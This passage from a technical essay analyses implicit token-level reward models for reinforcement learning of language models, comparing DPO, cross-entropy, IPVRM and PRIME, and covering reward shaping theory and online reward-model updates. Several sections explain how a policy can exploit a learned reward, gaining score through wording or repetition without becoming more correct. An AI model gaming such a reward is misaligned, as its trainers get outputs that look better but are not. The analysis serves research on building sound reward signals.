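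(Yuan and colleagues print this loss without the minus signs. Minimising their version would train the model to prefer wrong answers.)

DPO's loss compares a correct answer $y^+$ with a wrong answer $y^-$ to the same prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(r_\phi(y^+) - r_\phi(y^-)\right)$$

Cross-entropy can use any labeled answer, even if there is only one per prompt. DPO needs a right and a wrong answer to the same prompt, so it can't use prompts that the model always or never solves. With two sampled answers per prompt, even a prompt with a 50% success rate gives a usable pair only half the time. Yuan and colleagues found that two answers per prompt were too few for DPO, while cross-entropy still produced a useful reward model with only one.

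In the previous sections, a perfectly fitted reward model scored correct answers exactly 1 higher than wrong ones. These losses push the gap past 1. In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1 means that the correct answer wins 73% of comparisons, but with a verifier's labels it wins all of them, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. (This point and the bound below are derived from the formulas.) The final gap, and with it how much $r_\phi(y)$ weighs against the verifier's reward, therefore depends on the learning rate and on when training stops. A wide gap in the right direction can't put a wrong answer first.

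Cross-entropy also conflicts with the normalisation constraint. A low loss requires scores well above zero for correct answers, but on a prompt that the reference solves half the time, their average can't exceed 0.035 at β = 0.05. The sigmoid of 0.035 is 0.509, which is barely better than a coin flip. So the average loss on fresh answers from the reference has a floor, even if every wrong answer gets an extremely low score:

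| Reference's success rate | Highest average score for correct answers | Lowest possible average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.115 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.035 | 0.34 |
| 90% | 0.005 | 0.62 |

On easy prompts, the loss can't fall far below the 0.69 that results from scoring every answer zero. This floor doesn't apply to the training set, because the model can enormously raise the probability of a few particular answers, so a training loss far below the floor suggests memorisation. DPO has no such floor, because its loss depends only on the difference between the scores of right and wrong answers, and the scores of wrong answers can fall without limit.

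### Many allocations of one sum

Only the sum $r_\phi(y)$ enters either loss, so a limited training set leaves the individual token rewards poorly determined.

Suppose we use the two-token vocabulary again, with a uniform reference and β = 1, and the training set contains only AB, marked correct, and BA, marked wrong. Model 1 gives A and B equal probability as the first token and gives B a probability of 0.8 as the second. Model 2 gives A a probability of 0.8 as the first token and gives A and B equal probability as the second.

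| Answer | Label | Model 1, token rewards | Model 1, sum | Model 2, token rewards | Model 2, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | correct | 0, 0.470 | 0.470 | 0.470, 0 | 0.470 |
| BA | wrong | 0, −0.916 | −0.916 | −0.916, 0 | −0.916 |
| AA | none | 0, −0.916 | −0.916 | 0.470, 0 | 0.470 |
| BB | none | 0, 0.470 | 0.470 | −0.916, 0 | −0.916 |

The two models have the same cross-entropy and DPO losses, but model 1 has learned that good answers end in B, and model 2 has learned that they begin with A. The labels don't determine which is right. The models' totals for AA differ, as do their totals for BB, so how a model allocates credit within the answers it was trained on affects how it scores new ones.

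Holding the totals fixed isolates the effect of how the reward is allocated across tokens. The table compares assigning model 2's totals for all four answers at the first token, as model 2 does, with assigning them entirely at the last token. It gives the expected gradient for the logit of A at each position, under a uniform policy with no outcome reward. These values are derived, like the example itself.

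| Payment | Full return, first token | Full return, second token | Single-token reward, first token | Single-token reward, second token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the first token | 0.347 | 0 | 0.347 | 0 |
| At the last token | 0.347 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With full undiscounted returns, the reward allocation changes only the baseline. After the prefix A, both second tokens have a return of 0 under the first allocation and 0.470 under the second, so neither allocation gives one token an advantage over the other. The first token's return is the same under both allocations.

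If each token's own reward is used as its advantage, the update depends on how the reward is divided among the tokens. When the first token alone determines the total but the whole reward is assigned to the last token, the first token gets an advantage of zero and the policy learns nothing. Using single-token rewards this way is equivalent to setting the discount to zero, so it requires a reward model that assigns credit to the right tokens.

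### Selecting answers: the 2024 starting point

Yuan and colleagues took 33,000 maths prompts and sampled eight answers to each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model from which they also trained their reward models. They then had each reward model pick the best of 64 answers to every problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The answers came from three models.

Their main comparison is with Math-Shepherd, which labels a step by sampling continuations from it and checking whether they reach the right answer. They also retrained AutoPSV, which labels steps by changes in a verifier's confidence, and tested several published reward models; the table includes the two best. NCA and KTO are two further losses for the implicit reward model. The averages in the last column are calculated from the published scores.

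| How the answer is chosen | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 | 39.1 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B, no reference | 18.4 | 52.2 | 71.0 | 47.2 |
| AutoPSV | 22.2 | 52.2 | 62.4 | 45.6 |
| Math-Shepherd | 26.8 | 52.8 | 68.8 | 49.5 |
| RLHFlow-8B-Mistral-Data | 30.2 | 50.6 | 71.2 | 50.7 |
| RLHFlow-8B-DS-Data | 25.2 | 55.8 | 73.0 | 51.3 |
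| Implicit, KTO | 18.6 | 50.8 | 67.2 | 45.5 |
| Implicit, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 53.0 | 67.2 | 49.4 |
| Implicit, cross-entropy, balanced per prompt | 26.2 | 54.6 | 72.0 | 50.9 |
| Implicit, NCA | 28.0 | 55.2 | 71.6 | 51.6 |
| Implicit, DPO | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 | 52.7 |

DPO did best, 3.2 points above Math-Shepherd, while plain cross-entropy tied with Math-Shepherd. When selection from 4 and 16 answers is also counted, cross-entropy leads Math-Shepherd by 48.4 to 47.8. Training with cross-entropy on equal numbers of right and wrong answers per prompt improved its results. Plain cross-entropy and KTO also did worse than majority voting, although combining either with voting did better than voting alone.

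Choosing answers by the model's log-probabilities, without any reward training, gains 8.1 points over a single answer, compared with 13.6 for the DPO reward model. The KTO reward model chooses answers less well than the model without reward training.

Yuan and colleagues ranked each answer by its lowest step reward, so these scores depend on how the reward is divided among the steps as well as on the sum, and they don't directly test $r_\phi(y)$. They show that the step rewards are useful for selecting answers, but a policy trained on the sum would be optimising a different quantity from the one used for ranking.

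The reduction in compute is clearer. With ten steps per answer and eight continuations per step, Math-Shepherd generates 80 additional answers to label one. Data collection and training together took 38.8 times as much compute for Math-Shepherd as for the cross-entropy reward model. This ratio measures compute, although the abstract reports it as less than 1/38 of the training *data*. Both methods learned from the same prompts and answers.

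Adding answers per prompt helped more than adding prompts. Removing near-duplicate answers lowered scores by about two points on average, roughly the drop one would expect from the smaller dataset. Adding general or coding prompts didn't help on maths.

Yuan and colleagues then trained the DPO reward model further on Math-Shepherd's step labels. The average over all selection sizes fell from 50.4 to 50.1 (recomputed, since the published averages don't match their rows). They warn against concluding that step labels are useless, because the labels were noisy and the training method may not have been the best. The experiment may also have been an unfair test of step labels, because the printed loss contains the absolute value of the step reward. If the code did too, a positive label would have pushed a negative reward further down.

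### A good judge can be a bad writer

A reward model of this type is still a language model, so it can also solve the problems itself. Yuan and colleagues tried this on MATH-500:

| Model | Accuracy as a solver |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before reward training | 45.2 |
| After DPO | 25.8 |
| After cross-entropy | 28.6 |
| After NCA | 35.6 |
| After KTO | 46.6 |

The best and worst reward models swap places when ranked as solvers. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain how this is possible. They prove that the log-ratio can rank every correct answer above every wrong one by a fixed margin even if the model's probability of writing a correct answer barely grows. In their experiment, a model learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles (routes that visit every point of a graph once) with 99.3% accuracy but could not write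 a single correct one.

The DPO model's accuracy fell, however, which matters for reinforcement learning. The following derivation assumes that the accuracies in the table roughly match what sampling at temperature 1 would give. Reward training cut the total probability of correct answers from 45.2% to 25.8% and raised that of wrong answers from 54.8% to 74.2%. The ratio $\pi_\phi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ therefore averages about 0.57 over the reference's correct answers and 1.35 over its wrong ones. The same reward model is good at picking correct answers from ordinary samples, so a few wrong answers with very high ratios probably account for the 1.35 average.

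Training a policy on $r_\phi(y)$ will push it toward those answers. If the token rewards replace the verifier and the KL weight equals β, the optimal policy is the reward model, which solves 25.8% of the problems. The trainer can find such answers with little compute before any reinforcement learning by sampling from the reward model and running the verifier on the samples.

### Training the score of every prefix

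To remove the mismatch between training on whole answers and scoring prefixes, Gao and colleagues keep the log-ratio but train it at every prefix. Their Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, divides each prefix score by the number of tokens so far, $\bar{v}_t = q_t / t$, and fits the result to the final outcome:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPVRM}} = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( r_o(y) \log \sigma(\bar{v}_t - m) + (1 - r_o(y)) \log\left[1 - \sigma(\bar{v}_t + m)\right] \right)$$

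The margin $m$ pushes the scores of successful and failed answers further apart.

Every prefix of a correct answer gets the label 1, even if some of its steps are mistakes that the model later repaired. The rest of the answer is one random continuation from the prefix, so its outcome is one sample for estimating the chance of success from that point. Over many answers, the score should approach that chance. If training uses a margin and data with one correct and one wrong answer per prompt, the score is no longer a calibrated probability.

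Gao and colleagues tested whether reward models can find the wrong step in a solution, using the benchmark ProcessBench. These are the average F1 scores:

| Reward model | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EndoRM (no reward training) | 30.6 | 30.8 | 30.2 | 28.8 |
| Log-ratio, DPO | 27.8 | 42.4 | 27.5 | 31.9 |
| Log-ratio, cross-entropy | 25.4 | 42.2 | 27.9 | 30.0 |
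| Q-RM (not a log-ratio) | 38.2 | 45.3 | 27.3 | 37.7 |
| IPVRM | 39.1 | 45.6 | 34.0 | 38.3 |

On the two smallest models, both sequence-level losses did worse than EndoRM, which takes token rewards from a fine-tuned model without training a reward model. IPVRM's lead is large on those models but only about three points on the 8-billion-parameter model. The differences are much smaller when the task is to select whole answers. On Qwen3-0.6B, IPVRM averages 28.1, DPO 26.3 and cross-entropy 25.1, and on Qwen3-8B all three are within 0.1 of each other. We would expect this if the older losses fit the sum reasonably well but leave its individual terms uncertain.

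However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of allocation, because all the reward models were trained on answers with steps tagged as assessing, advancing or verifying, and ProcessBench solutions aren't in that format. Some of IPVRM's advantage may come from generalising better to the new format. The choice of which prefixes to emphasise does matter. Putting more weight on early prefixes improved error-finding on Qwen3-0.6B from 39.1 to 40.1, and putting more weight on late prefixes improved selection on MATH-500 from 45.2 to 46.5.

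### What the prefix scores did for the policy

Gao and colleagues then trained policies with GRPO, adding the advantages from each reward model to those from the verifier. They averaged the scores over five maths benchmarks, with eight answers per problem.

| Training signal | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | 14.5 | 33.5 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| Verifier plus log-ratio, DPO | 14.0 | 34.3 | 4.5 | 8.8 |
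| Verifier plus IPVRM | 16.3 | 36.3 | 4.7 | 9.9 |
| Verifier plus IPVRM, with DistRL | 16.7 | 37.7 | 4.8 | 10.3 |

The DPO-trained reward produced a worse policy than training with the verifier alone in two of four cases. A cross-entropy reward model, tested on the two smallest models, scored 13.3 on Qwen3-0.6B, also below the verifier alone. IPVRM beat the verifier alone in every case, but its gains on the Llama models are tiny and the published table has no error bars.

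The new loss accounts for only part of the gain. With DistRL on Qwen3-0.6B, replacing the cross-entropy reward model with IPVRM raised the score from 14.7 to 15.4. A method of balancing right and wrong answers when retraining the reward model during the run then raised it to 16.7.

*DistRL* also updates likely next tokens that the policy didn't sample. Their continuations are unknown, so their advantage is the single-token difference, which is the case where allocation matters. Gao and colleagues completed 2,500 alternative branches and found a correlation of 0.02 between this difference and the final outcome. A low correlation is expected, because a single completed branch is a noisy measure and one token rarely decides an answer. They describe the difference as a local signal that steers the policy towards tokens that the reward model scores highly, so its quality depends on the quality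 of those scores.

The switch from averages to sums creates another problem (a derivation from their definitions). IPVRM trains $\bar{v}_t$, but its token rewards are differences of $q_t = t\,\bar{v}_t$:

$$r_t = q_t - q_{t-1} = \bar{v}_t + (t-1)(\bar{v}_t - \bar{v}_{t-1})$$

A token that leaves the chance of success unchanged should receive zero reward, but here it receives $\bar{v}_t$. At position 501, a token that keeps the score at 5 receives 5, while one that lowers it to 4.99 receives −0.01. So filler receives a positive reward in an answer that already looks promising. Gao and colleagues standardise the rewards within each prompt's group of answers, which controls their scale, but filler in a promising answer still receives more than filler in an unpromising one.

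Training every prefix therefore doesn't make the added reward preserve the optimal policy, because the final score still differs between answers and still enters the advantage. It would be safer to use IPVRM only as a baseline, with the advantage $r_o(y) - \sigma(\bar{v}_{t-1})$. The first token has no previous score, so a constant such as 0.5 would replace the sigmoid there. Unlike the sigmoid of an ordinary prefix score, $\sigma(\bar{v}_{t-1})$ comes from a model trained on unfinished answers.

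### Whether the log-ratio itself is at fault

Gao and colleagues say the problem is what training makes the log-ratio represent, not the log-ratio itself. A year earlier, several of the same researchers had blamed the log-ratio itself in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025). That paper argues that the same probability has to both predict text and judge it, and that a model can assign high probability to a wrong token. In its example from a set of school maths problems, a DPO-trained reward model gives large rewards to line breaks and overlooks the dollar amounts that determine whether the answer is right.

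Q-RM instead takes a token's reward from the raw output score of a separate model. It needs no reference model, and the scores don't have to form a probability distribution. In the paper's experiments, policies trained with Q-RM had higher average accuracy than those trained with a token-level process reward model, by 4.56 points with PPO and 5.73 with REINFORCE.

The ProcessBench results favour the later view, since IPVRM is a log-ratio and does at least as well as Q-RM on all four models. But better training doesn't remove the normalisation constraint, so a token can still lose reward because another token with the same meaning gained it.

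### Reliance on wording

Razin and colleagues show how serious that can be by comparing implicit reward models with *explicit* ones, which use a small linear layer to compute the score from the language model's internal representation of the whole answer. They trained both kinds from the same language models, on the same pairs and with the same loss.

The simplest test used prompts about whether the model agrees with a statement. The researchers wrote four answers that agree and four that disagree, and trained explicit and implicit reward models to score agreement higher. Both kinds of model ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100% accuracy, while the implicit ones fell to about 2%. Random guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models had learned to score disagreement higher almost always when the wording was new.

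Their analysis of the gradient explains the reversal. When training raises the probability of "Yes" at the start of an answer, "Sure", which could have stood in the same place, loses probability and its reward falls. Likewise, lowering the probability of "No" raises that of "Nope". In a simplified case with one-token answers and fixed internal representations, they prove that an implicit reward model has exactly 50% accuracy on tokens it hasn't trained on, while an explicit one can still get them right.

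Real data give a more mixed picture. These accuracies are averages over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each trained with three random seeds:

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | New wording or language | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
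| Maths | Maths from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit reward models aren't always worse, and they did better when chat-trained models had to judge maths and code. For a maths run, though, the fifth row is worrying. The implicit models were nearly perfect on answers like those in training but close to chance on maths answers from another source. Razin and colleagues ruled out the reference model and the use of intermediate tokens as explanations for the gap.

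The experiments tested only complete answers and pairwise training, so the results don't measure the quality of individual token rewards, but they do bear directly on $r_\phi(y)$. If that term stays in the objective, the policy can raise its reward by changing its wording without changing whether the answer is right, and reinforcement learning will find wording that does this. Reinforcement learning also moves the policy's answers away from those the reward model was trained on, towards the conditions in which accuracy fell to 51.5%.

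If we apply the last-token repair or use the reward model only as a baseline, the model's higher scores for certain phrases add only noise to the gradient.

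## Updating the reward model while the policy trains

As the policy trains, its answers drift away from those the reward model was trained on. Many trainers therefore use an *online update*, which retrains the reward model during the run on the policy's new answers and the verifier's labels. Each update changes the prefix scores, but the 1999 theorem assumes a fixed potential. A later result covers changing potentials, but only under conditions that implicit rewards don't fully meet.

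### Potentials that change over time

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, gave the potential a second argument, the time at which the agent arrived in the state:

$$F = \gamma\, \Phi(s', t') - \Phi(s, t)$$

Here the agent arrives in state $s$ at time $t$ and in the next state $s'$ at time $t'$. It receives a potential when it enters a state and loses the same amount when it leaves, even if the potential function has changed in between.

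The shaping rewards telescope as long as each step subtracts the potential that was recorded on arrival at the previous state. Let γ = 1 and let $c_k$ be the potential recorded on arrival at $s_k$. The step into $s_k$ earns $c_k - c_{k-1}$, so the steps add up to $c_T - c_0$. The intermediate values cancel as before, even if different versions of the potential function produced them.

The cancellation fails if the code evaluates the potential again on leaving. Write $d_k$ for that second value. The sum becomes

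$$c_T - d_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{T-1} (c_k - d_k)$$

Here is an example with invented numbers, where retraining lowers the potentials while the agent is partway through an episode:

| State | Potential on entering | Potential re-evaluated on leaving | Reward for entering, recorded values | Reward for entering, re-evaluated values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| After token 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
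| After token 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Finished answer | 0 | – | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Total | | | 0 | 1.0 |

With re-evaluated values, the answer gains 1.0, which equals a verifier's reward for a correct answer. A wrong answer on the same path would also gain 1.0.

Devlin and Kudenko's proof sums over infinitely many steps, so the sum has no final potential. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) note in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that this works only when episodes never end. In a finite episode, the last potential stays in the sum, so the terminal condition also applies to potentials that change over time.

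To show that the potential never has to converge, Devlin and Kudenko gave an agent a new random potential between 0 and 50 each time it entered a square of a maze. The agent received a reward of -1 for every step and 100 for reaching the goal. A second agent got random potentials that tended to increase with distance from the goal. Over 100 repetitions, both agents learned the shortest route of 41 steps, although they learned it more slowly than an agent without shaping. This contradicted a common intuition that an agent can't converge before its reward function does.

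### One copy of the reward model per answer

In language-model training, the policy usually finishes an answer before one frozen copy of the reward model, $\pi_{\phi_k}$ for batch $k$, scores the whole text in a single pass. All the prefix scores come from the same copy, so the token rewards add up to exactly $r_{\phi_k}(y)$, however often the trainer updates the reward model between batches.

A trainer can still break this by storing scores. Suppose the token rewards for an answer add up to 5 under an old copy of the reward model, and the last-token repair then subtracts 4.2, the sequence log-ratio from a newer copy. This leaves a reward of 0.8. The same problem can arise if the system scores a long interaction turn by turn while the reward model is changing. Müller and Kudenko's vision-language method reuses old transitions but avoids the problem by recomputing the shaping rewards of all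 stored transitions after each update of the potential.

What changes from batch to batch is the end value. Without the repair, training on batch $k$ maximises

$$J_k(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r_o(y) + r_{\phi_k}(y)\right]$$

and each new copy of the reward model defines a new objective. Suppose that a wrong answer's log-ratio is 10 nats above a correct one's early in the run and 30 nats above it later. At β = 0.05, the threshold for a reversal is 20 nats, so the best answer changes from the correct one to the wrong one although nobody has touched a setting. Indexing the potential by time doesn't help, because each batch already has an exact telescoping sum and the trouble lies in what it telescopes to.

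### Optimum, convergence and path

"Policy invariance under a changing potential" can mean that the best policy stays the best at every moment, that learning reaches it, or that the potential doesn't affect how learning gets there. These three claims need separate arguments.

Devlin and Kudenko's algebra supports the claim about the optimum. If every finished answer has a potential of zero, no version of the potential changes the ranking of answers. The added reward $r_{\phi_k}(y)$ does not meet this condition in any batch where it differs between answers.

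Convergence also depends on the learning algorithm. With the last-token repair and full undiscounted returns, the expected gradient at every batch equals that of the verifier's reward. By the baseline argument, this holds whichever copy of the reward model supplies the prefix scores, provided that copy hasn't yet trained on the answers it scores. A run with the repair should therefore converge under the same conditions as an outcome-only run, as long as the prefix scores don't make the gradient too noisy. Without the repair, the policy is trained on an objective that may keep changing indefinitely.

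The claim about the path is false, because even a fixed potential changes what an agent tries first, which is why people use one. For agents that learn a table of action values, a fixed potential has the same effect as starting with different values in the table, according to an earlier result. Devlin and Kudenko prove that no starting values can reproduce a changing potential, because those values are set before the later changes are known.

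In a single-agent problem this affects only exploration, but exploration can determine which policy is learned when training could settle on any of several. In a two-agent coordination game, pairs trained without shaping learned the best joint policy less than 10% of the time. Pairs trained with random potentials learned it more often because they explored differently. A language model can also get stuck in many ways, because it can't reinforce a correct approach that it has stopped sampling.

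These distinctions resolve the apparent disagreement between Müller and Kudenko, who keep updating their potential, and *Length Value Model*, which recommends freezing it. Müller and Kudenko rely on the 2012 proof to claim that the optimum is preserved, and the claim holds for their method because every terminal potential is zero. *Length Value Model* is right that the 1999 theorem doesn't directly cover a changing potential, but this doesn't show that the optimum moves. Its recommendation makes more sense as advice about convergence, since a frozen potential gives the policy a fixed reward to train on.

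Freezing the model also has a drawback. The model in *Length Value Model* predicts how much text remains under the policy that wrote its training answers, so its predictions become outdated if the policy in training learns to write shorter answers. They remain a valid potential but become less informative. The paper leaves reinforcement learning to future work, so it has no experiment comparing freezing with updating. Neither paper's argument covers a run that adds $r_\phi(y)$ and leaves it in the total.

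### Learning a potential from arbitrary advice

An earlier method also learned its potential alongside the policy, but the claim that it preserved the optimal policy was wrong. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* to let an expert reward any behaviour directly, such as by giving a reward of 1 for every move right or down, without the risk that the agent would pursue these rewards for their own sake.

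The method trains a second value function Φ on $-R^\dagger$, the negative of the expert's reward, while the agent learns its task, and uses the successive estimates as a changing potential. Once Φ has converged, by the Bellman equation, Φ at the current step equals $-R^\dagger$ plus the discounted expected Φ at the next step. The agent's expected shaping reward, the potential difference $\gamma\Phi(\text{next}) - \Phi(\text{now})$, is therefore exactly $R^\dagger$.

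In a 20-by-20 grid, an agent that received the expert's reward directly got worse over time because it found a loop that kept giving it reward forever. The agent with the learned potential Φ reached the goal sooner than an agent without advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues also argued that the optimal policy was preserved if Φ started at zero.

Behboudian and colleagues found the error in that argument. Shaping lowers the value of action $a$ in state $s$ by the current estimate $\Phi_t(s, a)$, but the 2015 proof subtracted the initial estimate $\Phi_0(s, a)$, which is correct only for the first action of the whole run. Starting Φ at zero therefore doesn't remove the bias. Because this potential depends on the action as well as the state, the bias differs between actions and can change which one looks best. Devlin and Kudenko's result still holds because a potential that depends only on the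 state lowers the values of all actions in a given state equally.

A shorter derivation, which comes from neither paper, also shows that something had to be wrong. If the shaping reward equals $R^\dagger$ in expectation, the agent maximises the task reward plus $R^\dagger$. The expert may choose any $R^\dagger$, including one that makes a bad policy optimal, so a method can't both deliver an arbitrary reward in full and leave the optimal policy unchanged.

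With γ = 1 and a potential of zero at the end, action-dependent shaping adds up to $-\Phi(s_0, a_0)$, which depends on the agent's first action. Implicit rewards have the same defect because they add up to $r_\phi(y)$, which depends on the finished answer.

Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the failure in a four-square grid, with an expert who rewarded the agent for moving away from the goal. The 2015 method never found the optimal policy, even with more exploration. Correcting the action choice by the current $\Phi_t$ fixed that, but when the expert gave good advice, the agent learned more slowly than with no advice. They attribute this to Φ becoming more negative as it is trained on positive advice. The correction uses the latest value of Φ, while the rewards already given used earlier, less negative values, so the mismatch discourages the behaviour the expert recommended.

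Their replacement, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns action values $Q$ from the task reward only, learns Φ separately, and picks the action with the highest

$$Q(s, a) - \xi\, \Phi(s, a)$$

The weight ξ falls from 1 to 0 over a set number of episodes, so the advice guides early behaviour and then disappears. PIES found the optimal policy with the bad expert, and it learned faster than the unshaped agent when the advice was good. However, these results relied on tuning the decay speed to each case. The best setting was 5 episodes for the bad expert and 50 for the good one, and someone with untested advice wouldn't know which to choose.

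A comparable approach for implicit rewards would multiply $r_\phi(y)$ by a weight that falls to zero before the run ends. The final objective would then be the verifier's reward $r_o(y)$ alone, regardless of the reward model. This wouldn't undo all of the reward model's earlier effects, because the policy may already have stopped producing some correct answers.

### PRIME's training loop

PRIME has no such decay and uses its reward model throughout. The policy, the reward model and the reference all start as copies of one model, which has had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT, training on example answers). Each iteration in the published algorithm then goes as follows:

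1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, four in the main experiments.
2. The verifier marks each answer right or wrong.
3. A filter keeps the prompts on which the policy's success rate is between 0.2 and 0.8. With four answers, that means one, two or three correct ones.
4. The reward model and the reference score every token of the remaining answers.
5. The reward model takes a training step on those answers and their labels, using cross-entropy.
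6. The code computes advantages from the outcome and process rewards.
7. The policy takes its own training step with PPO's clipped loss.

The filter keeps only prompts that have both right and wrong answers, a mix that Yuan and colleagues found helpful for training a reward model with cross-entropy. On the prompts it removes, the answers are all correct or all wrong, so their rewards would differ only through $r_\phi(y)$.

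Updating the reward model makes each iteration noticeably longer. Cui and colleagues measured 680 seconds per iteration for PRIME and 531 for the outcome-only run, almost entirely because updating the reward model took 151 seconds. They call this 24% more time, but their figures give 28%. PRIME needed only 40% of the steps to reach the same training reward, so it still took about half the time overall.

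### Scoring before or after the update

In the algorithm above, the reward model scores the answers before it trains on them. The paper's text gives the opposite order, updating the reward model before computing the token rewards. The README of the code repository, *PRIME* (2025), matches the algorithm, with scoring first, then the reward model update, then advantage estimation. A README can be out of date, so anyone who reuses the trainer would need to check the code to confirm the order.

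The reward model and the reference start out identical, so if the code scores the first batch before updating the reward model, every process reward in that batch is zero up to rounding. If the rewards are clearly different from zero, the reward model has already trained on the labels.

The order matters because a training step pulls each answer's score towards its own label. For one plain gradient step with learning rate η, ignoring the other answers in the batch, the change is approximately

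$$\Delta r_\phi(y) \approx \eta\, \beta^2 \left(r_o(y) - \sigma(r_\phi(y))\right) \left\| \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y) \right\|^2$$

This formula and the next example are derived from the cross-entropy loss. The change is positive for correct answers and negative for wrong ones, so rescoring mostly repeats the verifier's labels. But the size of the last factor differs between answers, so two equally correct answers can receive different bonuses just because one has a larger gradient.

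Rescoring also means the prefix score is no longer a valid baseline, because the updated reward model's parameters, and therefore every prefix score it computes, depend on the whole answer and its label.

In the two-token example, suppose the policy is uniform, AB is correct, AA is wrong, and the prefix A has a score of 0 before the update. Training on AB raises that score to 0.1, while training on AA lowers it to −0.1. With the advantage $r_o(y) - q_{t-1}$, the second token of AB now gets 0.9 instead of 1, and that of AA gets 0.1 instead of 0. The expected gradient for the second-token logit of A shrinks by a fifth, from −0.250 to −0.200, although a baseline should leave it unchanged. In a large batch each answer moves the reward model much less, so the bias will usually be smaller, but scoring the answers before the update avoids it entirely and saves a forward pass.

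### Online against offline reward models

Cui and colleagues tested the online update with two initial reward models. One was the SFT model, which gives every token a reward of zero at first. The other was EurusPRM, which they had trained from the same SFT model on 500,000 additional answers generated by Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. They ran EurusPRM with and without updates during training.

Accuracy was measured as how often $r_\phi(y)$ was higher for the correct answer in a pair of one correct and one wrong answer. The frozen EurusPRM started with high accuracy and gradually lost it, while both updated reward models became more accurate during training. The policy trained with the updated EurusPRM did better than the one trained with the frozen copy, and the policy whose reward model started from the plain SFT model did much better than the one trained with the updated EurusPRM.

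Surprisingly, half a million extra samples made results worse. Cui and colleagues suspect that starting the policy and the reward model from the same checkpoint reduces the mismatch between the answers the policy writes and those the reward model has learned to judge. Another possible reason, which they don't test, is that EurusPRM's scores differ widely from the start, while the differences between the SFT model's scores start at zero and grow slowly. The verifier therefore dominates early in the SFT run, whereas $r_\phi(y)$ affects training from the first step in the EurusPRM run. Rescaling EurusPRM's initial scores would help distinguish these explanations.

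The frozen model's decline is good evidence against training the reward model once and never updating it. It fits Razin and colleagues' finding that the accuracy of implicit reward models can fall close to chance on maths answers from a new source. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026), a paper on training models for conversations, also describes token-level implicit rewards as generalising poorly.

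The rise in the updated models' accuracy is harder to interpret. Each run has its own policy, so the reward models judged different answers, and some of the improvement could come from answers that were easier to tell apart. It also matters whether the researchers measured accuracy before or after the reward model trained on the same answers, for the reason given above. The accuracy axis of the published plot stops at 75%. If the curves stay within that range, even the updated reward models misorder at least a quarter of the pairs, so $r_\phi(y)$ is still far from being a function of correctness.

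A reward model that starts from the SFT model and stays frozen always gives zero, which is the same as having no reward model, so there is no separate frozen version to compare with. Cui and colleagues therefore count PRIME's lead over the outcome-only run as further evidence for online updates. But that lead is evidence for PRIME's components together, including the sequence reward and the length term, and doesn't isolate the effect of updating.

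### Separating answers and rewarding repetition

Online training can make the added reward more or less harmful. If the reward model gets better at separating correct answers from wrong ones, $r_\phi(y)$ approaches a function of $r_o(y)$. In the limit, all correct answers to a prompt get the same score and all wrong answers get the same lower score, so adding $r_\phi(y)$ to the verifier's reward changes neither how the answers rank nor which ones tie.

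But the reward model also learns from the answers the policy writes. Cross-entropy raises the probability of correct answers in the batch, where common answers appear more often than rare ones. The following calculations are derivations and don't come from the cited papers. Suppose the policy gives a common correct answer a probability of 40%, a rare correct answer 10% and a wrong answer 50%. The reward model and the reference start out the same, and the reward model has a separate logit for each answer. After one small step on the average loss, the log-ratios are +0.24, +0.09 and −0.21, up to a common factor. Both correct answers now have a higher reward than the wrong one, but the common correct answer also has a higher reward than the rare one.

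With training to convergence on the current policy's answers, the result is even clearer. For correct answers, the best-fitting reward model satisfies

$$\pi_\phi(y) \propto \pi_\theta(y) \left(1 - \sigma(r_\phi(y))\right)$$

while the probability of wrong answers goes to zero. With a small β, the last factor hardly affects the score. (At β = 0.05, even a score of 2 changes by only about 0.07 because of it.) The reward model thus becomes a copy of the policy with the wrong answers removed. If $p_\theta$ is the policy's current success rate, a correct answer earns about

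$$r_\phi(y) \approx \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log \frac{1}{p_\theta}$$

The second term is the same for all correct answers to the prompt. The first term has the form of a KL penalty with the sign reversed, so it rewards the policy for having moved away from the reference, whatever the direction. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of at least β would cancel this term on correct answers, but PRIME's runs don't include one.

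Suppose that the policy in the example has since moved to 72%, 8% and 20%:

| Answer | Reference | Policy | Fitted reward model | Ratio to reference | $r_\phi$ at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, correct | 40% | 72% | 90% | 2.25 | 0.041 |
| Rare, correct | 10% | 8% | 10% | 1 | 0 |
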